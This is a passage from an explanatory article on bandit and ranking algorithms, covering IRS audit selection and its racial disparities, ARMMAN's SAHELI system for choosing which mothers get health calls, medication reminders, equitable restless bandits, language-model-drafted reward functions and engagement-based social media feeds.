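7. After the audits, it uses inverse-probability weights to estimate the total for all returns, and retrains the model.

Suppose 10,000 returns fall into three bins, and none of the 600 audits is reserved.

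| Bin | Returns | Expected audits | Chance of audit | Average extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7,000 | 60 | 0.9% | $500 |
| Medium risk | 2,000 | 180 | 9% | $2,000 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | $8,000 |

These audits would raise about $3.3 million, compared with $0.9 million from 600 random ones. The weighted estimate is still right on average, because each low-risk audit is counted as about 117 returns. But if one of those 60 audits uncovers a debt of $50,000, it adds $583 to the estimated average, which should be $1,550.

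The simulations on real audits had the same trade-off. The estimation errors in the table are percentages of the true average, and an audit counts as finding nothing if it found less than $200.

| Method | Revenue over nine years | Audits that found nothing | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
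| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steeper | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

All the methods except random selection raised similar amounts, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Greedy selection did well partly because the returns varied so much that it kept selecting new kinds of taxpayer. But its estimate of non-compliance was poor. The estimates in the greedy, UCB and epsilon-greedy rows use the model's predictions for everyone, and a model trained mostly on suspicious returns predicts ordinary ones poorly. Making 10% of the choices at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%.

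Adaptive Bin Sampling is almost unbiased, but its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is 25% to 31%, compared with about 10% for epsilon-greedy. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses, and under US government guidelines from 2018, estimates should be statistically valid. Bias also matters in practice because a biased model could miss the same form of evasion every year, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over the years. An agency that needs a good figure for one particular year might still reasonably prefer epsilon-greedy.

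The methods that raised more revenue also tended to audit people with higher incomes. This tendency was strongest for UCB, which picked more taxpayers with incomes above $1 million than greedy selection did but didn't raise more money. The model's errors were larger for high earners, and UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty was probably variation that more audits wouldn't reduce.

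The reward counts only the tax found. It leaves out whether audits deter other people from cheating and the time taken from people whose audits find nothing, which happens in about 220 of the 600 audits each year even under the greedy method.

### Which error to look for

The definition of the reward also affects who gets audited. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million US returns for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

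Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that the IRS pays out even when it exceeds the tax they owe. Software selected most of these audits without using race. Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

The researchers then used random audits, which had already established what each person owed, to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants. "Perfect information" means ranking people by what an audit would find.

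| Selection target | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect information | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, perfect information | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main programme for selecting these claimants looked for overclaimed credits. Such errors often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and Black claimants made them more often. One likely reason is that the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support that child. The claimants who owe the most in total are mostly people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black.

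Prediction errors widened the racial disparity from 1.08 percentage points under perfect information to 1.75 points when a model predicted overclaimed credits. One source of error was the birth records that the IRS used to check claims, which were more often missing the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

Looking for all underreported tax would reverse the disparity, with non-Black claimants audited at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. Audits would also cost more, because the IRS spends about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other claimant. But audits chosen with the predicted-tax model found about $4,200 more per audit than those chosen with the predicted-credit model, while the extra cost would average only about $310. The IRS would still need more experienced auditors, so in the short run it would probably have to audit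 fewer claimants.

If a bandit learned from ordinary audits and its reward was the amount the IRS disallowed, it could also learn to pick people who don't answer letters. Most IRS audits happen by post, and when a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Elzayn and colleagues note that failing to reply doesn't prove that a claim was wrong, and that it is more common among Black taxpayers.

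### The IRS in 2025 and 2026

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating their research and related work into its audit selection. Outsiders can't check whether any of the agency's current models explore deliberately, because it keeps its criteria secret to stop people from gaming them. According to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026), machine learning models now score returns for risk, and the IRS has focused this work on large companies, complex partnerships, wealthy people and owners of digital assets.

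Meanwhile, the agency has lost many of its auditors. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025. Sahadi (2026), in *What are your chances of being audited*, reports that just over a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue agents had left by that July. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year. Sahadi adds that AI could increase the number of postal audits, which are cheap to run. That could widen the racial gap that Elzayn and colleagues found, because postal audits accounted for nearly all of it.

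The IRS's records make it hard to tell how well its models work. In September 2026, a Treasury inspector general reported on five AI systems that help the agency choose its cases. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, two of the five had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data, and the IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November.

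Staff cuts may also damage the models used to choose audits. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* describes a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In the report, an IRS official said the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because it may no longer have the staff to audit them. Others warned that fewer audits would leave less data to train the models that choose future audits.

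## Choosing whom to help

Unlike an audit, which burdens the taxpayer, a call from a health worker usually helps the person who gets it. When health workers have time to call only a few of the people on their list, the rest miss out on that help.

The Indian charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, a programme that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than they can call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that researchers built with ARMMAN to choose whom to call. ARMMAN started using it in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

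### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

SAHELI treats each mother as an arm with two states. A mother is *engaging* in any week in which she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message, and *not engaging* otherwise. The reward is 1 for each engaging mother and 0 for each other mother. The budget is $K$ live calls per week. Mothers who get no call can still start or stop listening, which makes this a restless bandit.

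Suppose a health worker has time for one call this week and three mothers on the list.

| Mother | Chance of engaging next week without a call | With a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Bina | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Chitra | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

The rule picks Bina because a hundred calls to mothers like her would produce about 30 extra listeners, compared with 3 for mothers like Chitra and 2 for mothers like Asha. Chitra gets no call even though she is the least likely to listen. A system that ranked mothers by their risk of dropping out would call her first.

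Gains in a single week don't settle the matter if some mothers keep listening long after a call and others soon stop. Planning for this exactly is hopeless, because a group of 7,668 mothers has $2^{7668}$ possible combinations of states. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that scores each arm separately. Imagine that someone pays the charity a subsidy $\lambda$ for every week in which it doesn't call a particular mother. Her *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy at which skipping the call is as good as making it:

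$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}.$$

Here $Q_\lambda$ is the value of an action, including future subsidies. With two states, the equation becomes

$$\lambda = \gamma \times (\text{gain from the call}) \times \left[V_\lambda(\text{engaging}) - V_\lambda(\text{not engaging})\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $V_\lambda$ is the value of being in a state. If listening this week has no effect on later weeks, the bracket equals 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the indices are then 0.018 for Asha, 0.27 for Bina and 0.027 for Chitra.

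Now suppose Bina isn't listening, but once she starts, she has a 90% chance each week of continuing without further calls. The bracket becomes $1/(1 - 0.9 \times (0.9 - 0.2)) \approx 2.7$, and her index rises to 0.73. If a call raised her chance of listening only to 35%, her index would still be 0.36. A call with a smaller immediate effect can therefore have a higher index if the effect lasts longer.

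Each week, the system calls the $K$ mothers with the highest indices. This isn't always the best possible plan, but under certain technical conditions it approaches the best plan as the number of mothers grows.

SAHELI needs estimates of the four probabilities behind each index before it can start. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues estimated them for the first version from the records of 4,238 earlier participants, grouped into 40 clusters with similar listening habits. Few of these women had received a live call, so the researchers had to fill in the effect of a call for some clusters. The weekly rule also made no exploratory calls, so it could keep passing over mothers for whom the old records understated the effect of a call.

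### The listening trials

Mate and colleagues tested this version in 2021 on 23,003 women over seven weeks. Women in one group got no calls from ARMMAN unless they asked for one. In each of the other two groups, health workers called about 225 women a week, chosen by Whittle index in one group and in order of enrolment in the other.

The researchers counted how many fewer women were engaging each week than at the start and added up the weeks, so one "engagement drop" is one woman not listening for one week. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Using the Whittle index to choose whom to call prevented 622 of them (32%, p = 0.044), while calling in order of enrolment prevented 101 (5%, p = 0.74). The evidence that the Whittle index did better than enrolment order was weaker (p = 0.098). Preventing 622 drops means that about 89 more of the 7,668 women were listening in an average week.

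In the first week, all the index group's calls went to women who weren't engaging, compared with 64% of the enrolment-order group's calls. By week seven, 31% of those women had started listening again, compared with 14% of the non-engaging women called in order of enrolment. Part of that difference is probably because the index picked women from clusters with a good chance of success.

A second trial compared two ways of training the model. The 9,000 women in the trial were split equally into three groups, one for each method and one that received no calls. Health workers called 300 women a week in each treatment group for six weeks.

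In *two-stage learning*, a neural network first learns to predict each woman's four probabilities from details such as her age, education and income. Training makes these predictions fit past data as closely as possible. The system then calculates the Whittle indices in a separate step. *Decision-focused learning* uses the same kind of network but trains it on the result of the calls it would lead to. The system turns the predictions into indices and the indices into a calling policy, and estimates from old records how much listening that policy would have produced. It then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to raise this estimate, using the chain rule:

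$$\frac{d\,\text{OPE}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{OPE}}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{dw}.$$

OPE is the off-policy estimate of the reward, $\pi$ the calling policy, $W$ the indices and $P$ the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening by 10 points and another's by 14, and there is time for only one call. A model that predicts gains of 13 and 12 is nearly right, but following it means calling the first woman, who would benefit less. A model that predicts 25 and 40 is badly wrong, yet it ranks the women correctly, so the call goes to the second. The first model scores better under two-stage learning, which trains for accurate predictions, and the second scores better under decision-focused learning, which trains for good decisions.

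| Trial | Way of choosing | Calls | Drops prevented | Per 100 calls | Cut in drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women | Order of enrolment | about 1,575 | 101 | 6 | 5% |
| 23,003 women | Whittle index, two-stage | about 1,575 | 622 | 39 | 32% |
| 9,000 women | Whittle index, two-stage | 1,800 | 181 | 10 | 10% |
| 9,000 women | Whittle index, decision-focused | 1,800 | 560 | 31 | 31% |

ARMMAN adopted the decision-focused version. The two-stage method cut drops by 32% in one trial but only 10% in the other. Chance could explain much of the difference. The second trial also involved more calls to a much smaller group, so more of those calls probably went to women who were less likely to respond.

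### From listening to behaviour

Listening is a proxy for healthier behaviour, so it could rise without behaviour improving. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested the link in *Beyond Listenership*, a study that enrolled 34,453 women. They randomly assigned the women to a group that could get calls or to a control group. They also ran SAHELI on the control group, without making any calls, to identify the women it would have chosen. In the call records, listening rose by 3.6% among the women called and fell by 8.5% among those SAHELI identified in the control group.

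About three months after the birth, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to asked her 23 questions about her health knowledge and behaviour. Far fewer women reached this stage than had enrolled.

| Stage | Called group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by SAHELI | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the live call | 3,469 | no calls made |
| Gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
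| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The main results come from two of the study's three cohorts. In these, 30.6% of the women who got calls were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, a difference that is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098). When asked their baby's birth weight, women who got calls scored 83.6%, compared with 76.6% for the control group (p = 0.008).

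The birth weight result is odd because Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign of better knowledge, but they list only answers of 2.5 kg or more as correct. Under that scoring, a mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would get no credit. In both groups, 99% of women said they knew the weight.

If the calls changed nothing, 23 independent questions would still have a 69% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance, and a 17% chance of producing one of 0.008 or lower. None of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of questions. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its already high level of listening. This is plausible, but the headline figures leave out that cohort.

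The comparison also counts treated women only if they answered the live call, while the control group includes women who would never have picked up. People who answer calls from health workers may also be more likely to take their supplements. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole calcium gap. For it to do so, the women who don't answer would need a calcium rate of only about 3%, and many of them would presumably have missed the survey call too. An earlier study included everyone chosen for a call, whether or not they answered, and found no conclusive effect. The calls probably improved listening, but the evidence that they changed what women did is fairly weak.

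### Choosing when to call

Kilkari, an Indian government programme, sends weekly recorded messages to more than 10 million registered mothers. It phones each mother at random times and makes up to nine attempts per message, but still fails to reach about 23% of the mothers. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested a bandit that chooses among seven two-hour slots between 6:45 am and 8:45 pm. Each slot is an arm, and the reward is an answered call.

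Learning each woman's habits separately would take many missed calls. The researchers therefore assumed that a few underlying patterns explain most women's availability. If two women have answered in the evening and missed calls at midday, one woman's response to morning calls can help predict whether the other will answer in the morning.

After three weeks of calling everyone at random times, the bandit scheduled calls for 6,490 women for two weeks, while 6,416 others continued to get calls at random times. Women answered 46.3% of the bandit's calls and 44.8% of the random ones (p = 0.0006). The bandit's group was ahead by 0.5 percentage points before the change, so the improvement may be closer to one point than 1.5. A simpler rule, which used only each woman's own best time slot so far, had an off-policy estimate of 43.6%. That is slightly worse than random calling, which suggests that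 three weeks of data per woman isn't enough without pooling data across women.

Better timing is an easier case than SAHELI, because calling one woman at a convenient hour doesn't take a call away from anyone else. It also helps women stay enrolled, since Kilkari can drop those who hear less than a quarter of their messages for six weeks in a row. The trial was short, though, and didn't measure whether women listened after picking up.

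### Reminders to take medicine

A reminder system can learn what to say as well as when to say it. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 60 diabetes patients at a Boston hospital. Everyone got electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. Twenty-nine patients also got a daily text, and the other 31 got no reminders to take their medicine.

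The algorithm was a contextual bandit. Each day it chose whether the text should stress the benefits of taking the medicine or the dangers of skipping it, mention loved ones, ask a question, or report how many days the patient had taken their pills that week. The reward was the share of the day's doses that the patient took, as recorded by the pill bottles.

Patients who got texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. That is about twice the raw gap of 6.6 points, which is a reason for caution in such a small trial. The trial also had no group that received unpersonalised texts, so it supports sending daily texts but can't show that the learning algorithm made them work better.

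The texts seemed to help most among patients whose blood sugar was only moderately high, with an estimated gain of more than 30 points. Patients with the highest blood sugar showed no significant improvement. These subgroups were tiny, but if the pattern is real, a service with limited places would again have to choose between the patients it can help most and those in the worst health.

### Greatest gain or greatest need

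SAHELI's reward gives a week of listening the same weight for every mother. The call adds 3 points for Chitra and 30 for Bina, so Chitra would get it instead of Bina only if a week of her listening counted more than ten times as much as a week of Bina's. This would be the same kind of weight as the one on village bookings at the clinic, but much larger.

The reason to choose Bina is that a limited number of calls then helps more people. But *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) notes that many people value helping those in high need for its own sake, even if they benefit less than others would. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that prioritising by risk fits common intuitions about who deserves help.

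Need is also easier to measure than gain. A charity can check its predictions of who will stop listening against what women who got no call did. It can't check an individual prediction that a call will help, because it never sees the same woman both with and without the call. A ranking by estimated gain may therefore involve more guesswork than one would expect from its precise numbers.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk usually did better than choosing at random. Helping those who would gain the most did better still, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for high-risk people. However, this second result relied on simulated estimates of gains that were more accurate than many real datasets can provide.

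"Need" can also mean different things. Chitra may ignore the messages because she already sees a doctor regularly, while Bina may have a dangerous pregnancy and nobody else to ask. The two states don't capture this difference. A charity that ranked women by low engagement alone could miss those with the greatest medical need.

Eligibility rules also exclude some women before SAHELI ranks anyone. In the behaviour study, a woman was eligible only if she had answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks. ARMMAN used this rule to avoid calling dead numbers, but the rule also excluded women who had stopped answering. Another rule allowed only one live call per woman, which spread the calls more widely.

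### Equitable restless bandits

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that people who would benefit only slightly less than others may never get help. They describe a diabetes programme with a limited supply of blood sugar monitors and three groups of patients. The first group improves quickly with a monitor, the second also improves but needs the monitor for about twice as long, and the third improves without one. Maximising total improvement sends the monitors to the first group, while dividing them equally wastes some on the third. They instead want an objective that accounts for how each group ends up.

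Two alternatives to maximizing the total of the groups' results are max-min, which maximizes the lowest group's result, and Nash welfare, which maximizes the product of the results. Suppose two indivisible units of help are to be divided between two groups. With $b$ units, the first group achieves $2b + 1$ and the second achieves $4(b + 1)$. Maximizing the total gives both units to the second group, max-min gives both to the first, and Nash welfare gives one to each.

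| Objective | Units for each group | Results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Max-min | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

Of the three mothers, Chitra would get the call under max-min, because calling her is the only way to raise the lowest chance of listening. Bina would still get it under Nash welfare, because a call multiplies her chance by 2.5 and Chitra's by 1.6. If a call could raise Chitra's chance from 5% to 13%, she would get it under Nash welfare, even though she would gain 8 percentage points and Bina would gain 30.

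When groups differ in size, maximizing Nash welfare tends to give small groups too many monitors, because one more monitor raises a small group's total by a larger percentage than a big group's. Killian and colleagues correct this by simulating groups of equal size, dividing the budget between them and then scaling each share back to the group's real size.

They tested both objectives in simulations, including one based on a maternal health programme. In that simulation, the equitable policies reduced total reward by at most 15% and made results two to four times more equal between groups. Max-min was more wasteful in another simulation, where it kept sending help to groups that hardly responded. All these tests assumed that the planner knew how people would respond, which is the hardest thing for a charity to find out.

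### Letting health workers describe the goal

A charity's priorities can change when it moves into a new district or learns that some group is at higher risk, but few health workers can rewrite a reward function in code. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, do it from a request in plain English. The model drafts several reward functions, and the system simulates the calls each would lead to. Based on which groups listened in each simulation, the model picks the draft that best fits the request and uses it as a starting point for the next round.

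For a request to favour older mothers, the researchers wrote the reward $0.1s + 2s \times \text{oldest}$, where $s$ is 1 if the mother is engaging and "oldest" is 1 if she is in the oldest age group. The language model's final draft was $s + 0.2s \times \text{oldest}$, which favours the oldest mothers far less strongly.

Over 16 requests, the researchers scored each method on a scale where random calls get 0 and their own reward function gets 1. The drafted rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the standard reward that treats every mother equally. Vague requests could produce the wrong reward. By "technically challenged", the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, but one draft also favoured women who couldn't read or who preferred evening calls. The test used only simulations and English requests. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*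 (2025) addresses the same task and also uses a simulated calling programme.

A reward that follows the request can still harm people the request doesn't mention. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward drafted to favour low-income mothers reduced listening among highly educated mothers, a side effect that a health worker might never notice. When a request named two groups, the language model sometimes picked a reward that helped one and harmed the other.

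In the proposed remedy, the language model writes the drafts but does not choose between them. A separate program simulates each draft and scores it for every group or goal in the request. The health worker decides whether to combine these scores by taking their sum, their product or the lowest score, and can also add a goal of leaving other groups' results unchanged.

In simulations with 2,100 mothers, this method more than doubled the favoured groups' gains compared with the earlier system and cut unintended shifts between other groups by about two-thirds. Telling the earlier system to avoid such shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the favoured groups' gains. The researchers had to invent the effects of live calls in these simulations because real calls were too rare to estimate them well.

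Whoever writes the request still decides which women get fewer calls. ARMMAN says it will break down its programmes' results by caste, class, religion, age and tribal status, which could show whether a change in priorities has left a group behind. It also offers more tailored messages and two-way communication to women at high risk or with the greatest disadvantages. These may suit Chitra better than higher priority for a call that would probably not get her to listen.

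## Feeds and recommendations that learn from behaviour

A social media feed shows a user only some of the available posts, just as a charity can call only some of the mothers on its list. In both cases, an algorithm ranks the candidates and selects the top few. SAHELI's researchers surveyed mothers to check whether the calls led to healthier behaviour, but feed algorithms learn almost entirely from what users do on screen, such as clicking, watching, replying and hiding. The platform rarely finds out whether users were glad to have seen a post.

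### How a feed scores a post

Most large platforms rank posts by *predicted engagement*. A model estimates the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, report it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \Pr(\text{the user takes action } k).$$

The model learns from past behaviour how likely a user is to like, retweet or reply to a post, but people at the company decide how much weight each action gets. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its formula. According to a reading quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75.

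X published new code in 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through written with AI help, describes a model that predicts about sixty actions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Suppose a user follows two people. One has posted a holiday photo, and the other has posted a provocative opinion about parking charges.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
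|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Parking opinion | 4% | 4% | 0.02% | 0.173 |

The opinion ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The opinion's score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 − 234 × 0.0002. If X lowered the reply weight from 5 to 4, the photo would rank higher, with a score of 0.140 against the opinion's 0.133. With the 2023 reply weight of 27, the opinion would score almost three times as much as the photo.

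The formula multiplies the weight on reports by the predicted chance that this particular user will report the post. It doesn't count reports from other people, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) misreads it. The weight is large because the predicted chance is usually tiny. If that chance doubled here to 0.04%, the opinion's score would fall to 0.126, below the photo's. The weights therefore partly compensate for how rare each action is, so they don't directly show how much X values it.

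X then multiplies the total score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. This would also put the parking opinion behind the photo if the user didn't follow the parking opinion's author. When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20, which would double the photo's score to 0.30.

### Predicting and exploring

A feed that always ranks posts by predicted score is greedy and never explores. X's code makes a small exception by sometimes lifting one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place in the feed. The code includes a bandit that would choose this post by Thompson sampling on like rates, but X leaves it off by default.

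Spotify uses a bandit to decide how much of its home page should go to music and how much to podcasts. Its earlier method copied each listener's mix over the past 90 days, so someone who plays podcasts on the way to work would get the same mix on a Saturday night. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that also considers the time, the day and the device. The reward is 1 if the listener plays anything from the page and 0 otherwise. The system explores 1.5% of the time, and it learned more from trying mixes close to a listener's usual one than from trying every mix equally often.

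In a live test against the 90-day method, the new system's podcast recommendations led to a stream 36.6% more often, and its recommendations overall did so 3.9% more often. Total minutes played rose by 1.3%. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. Unlike the new system, the old method ignored the time and the device, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from exploring. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that their reward covers only short-term engagement, unlike the 60-day target in Spotify's earlier podcast work.

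Exploration can also change which posts or videos find an audience. An ordinary A/B test can't measure this, because both groups of users choose from the same videos. If exploration helps a new video succeed, the control group's recommender soon learns about it too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google avoided this problem by splitting the videos as well as the users on a short-video platform with billions of users. Each arm paired a share of the users with an equal share of the videos, and users were shown only the videos in their own arm.

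One arm used the existing system, which only predicted engagement. The other reserved some places for new and rarely watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it lost access to the reserved places and competed with the rest. The researchers counted only the reactions it received after that.

| Positive reactions after exploration | Period | Increase in videos that passed the mark |
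|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The existing system had evidently been missing videos that could become very popular, as well as ones with a small audience.

Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from each user for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a wider range. The daily number of users who had a satisfying session, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell steadily, and fell further when more videos were hidden. They infer that adding videos would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so adding obscure ones may have a smaller effect. Their six-week test of a ranking model with Thompson sampling provides more direct evidence. The number of satisfied users rose, and people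 reacted positively to 1.25% more topics.

### The case for learning from behaviour

Behaviour is by far the most plentiful evidence of what people like. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions from 9,386 people over six months, but received only 3,739 responses to their final survey. A platform that relied on surveys would know almost nothing about most of its users, and even less about a video uploaded an hour ago.

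Economists treat choices as *revealed preferences* because they consider choosing something good evidence of wanting it. Survey answers can be misleading too. Someone who says they want more foreign news may never open any, and a feed based on that answer would be dull and go unread.

Personalisation is also useful because no single ranking could suit everyone. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote a book on algorithmic harm, says "I like recommendation algorithms!" He would be grateful to hear about a new book on behavioural economics but doesn't want to see anything about hockey or Bach, though plenty of other people do.

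### When people choose what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that revealed preferences can mislead even a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. A party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it either way, though refilling it would probably be right if it had held salad.

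Their model gives each user a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. The user looks at one item after another. While the thoughtful side is interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average and costs $W$, the value of the time it takes. After each item, this interest continues with probability $q$. Once it has gone, further items are worth nothing but still cost $W$. The impulsive side wants another item with probability $p$, and whenever it does, the user keeps scrolling regardless. The paper calls $p$ the content's *moreishness*. The expected length of a visit and its expected net benefit are

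$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Here are some results with $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
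| As moreish as users will accept | 0.90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform can't tell the last two rows apart by the length of visits, but users gain 20 from one and nothing from the other. If the content's moreishness rises above 10/11, users quit and engagement drops from 20 items to zero. Measuring whether users return, as Netflix does, wouldn't give much warning, because in this model they keep coming back as long as they gain anything at all.

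Some moreishness can be good for users if it comes with better content. Suppose $\bar{v}$ rises from 2 towards 3 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1. Users then do best when $p$ is about 0.68 and visits last about 12 items. But visits keep getting longer as $p$ rises further, until they reach about 30 items and the net benefit is zero again.

In the model, a well-meaning platform still harms its users, so harm alone doesn't prove bad intentions. The model doesn't measure how much of a real feed is more like crisps than salad. It also treats the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's real ones, which seems right for someone who keeps losing evenings to an app and then deletes it, but less obviously right for someone who merely thinks they ought to enjoy documentaries more than they do.

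### Asking users about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

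For each tweet, participants said what emotions its author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about each side. The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

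| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the personalised feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, which led to similar conclusions.

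These results support both sides of the argument. People slightly preferred the personalised feed overall, and it made them happier as well as angrier. But they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the personalised feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

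Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Giving people what they say they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

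With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. Breaking them in favour of less hostile tweets seemed to help, as hostile content fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

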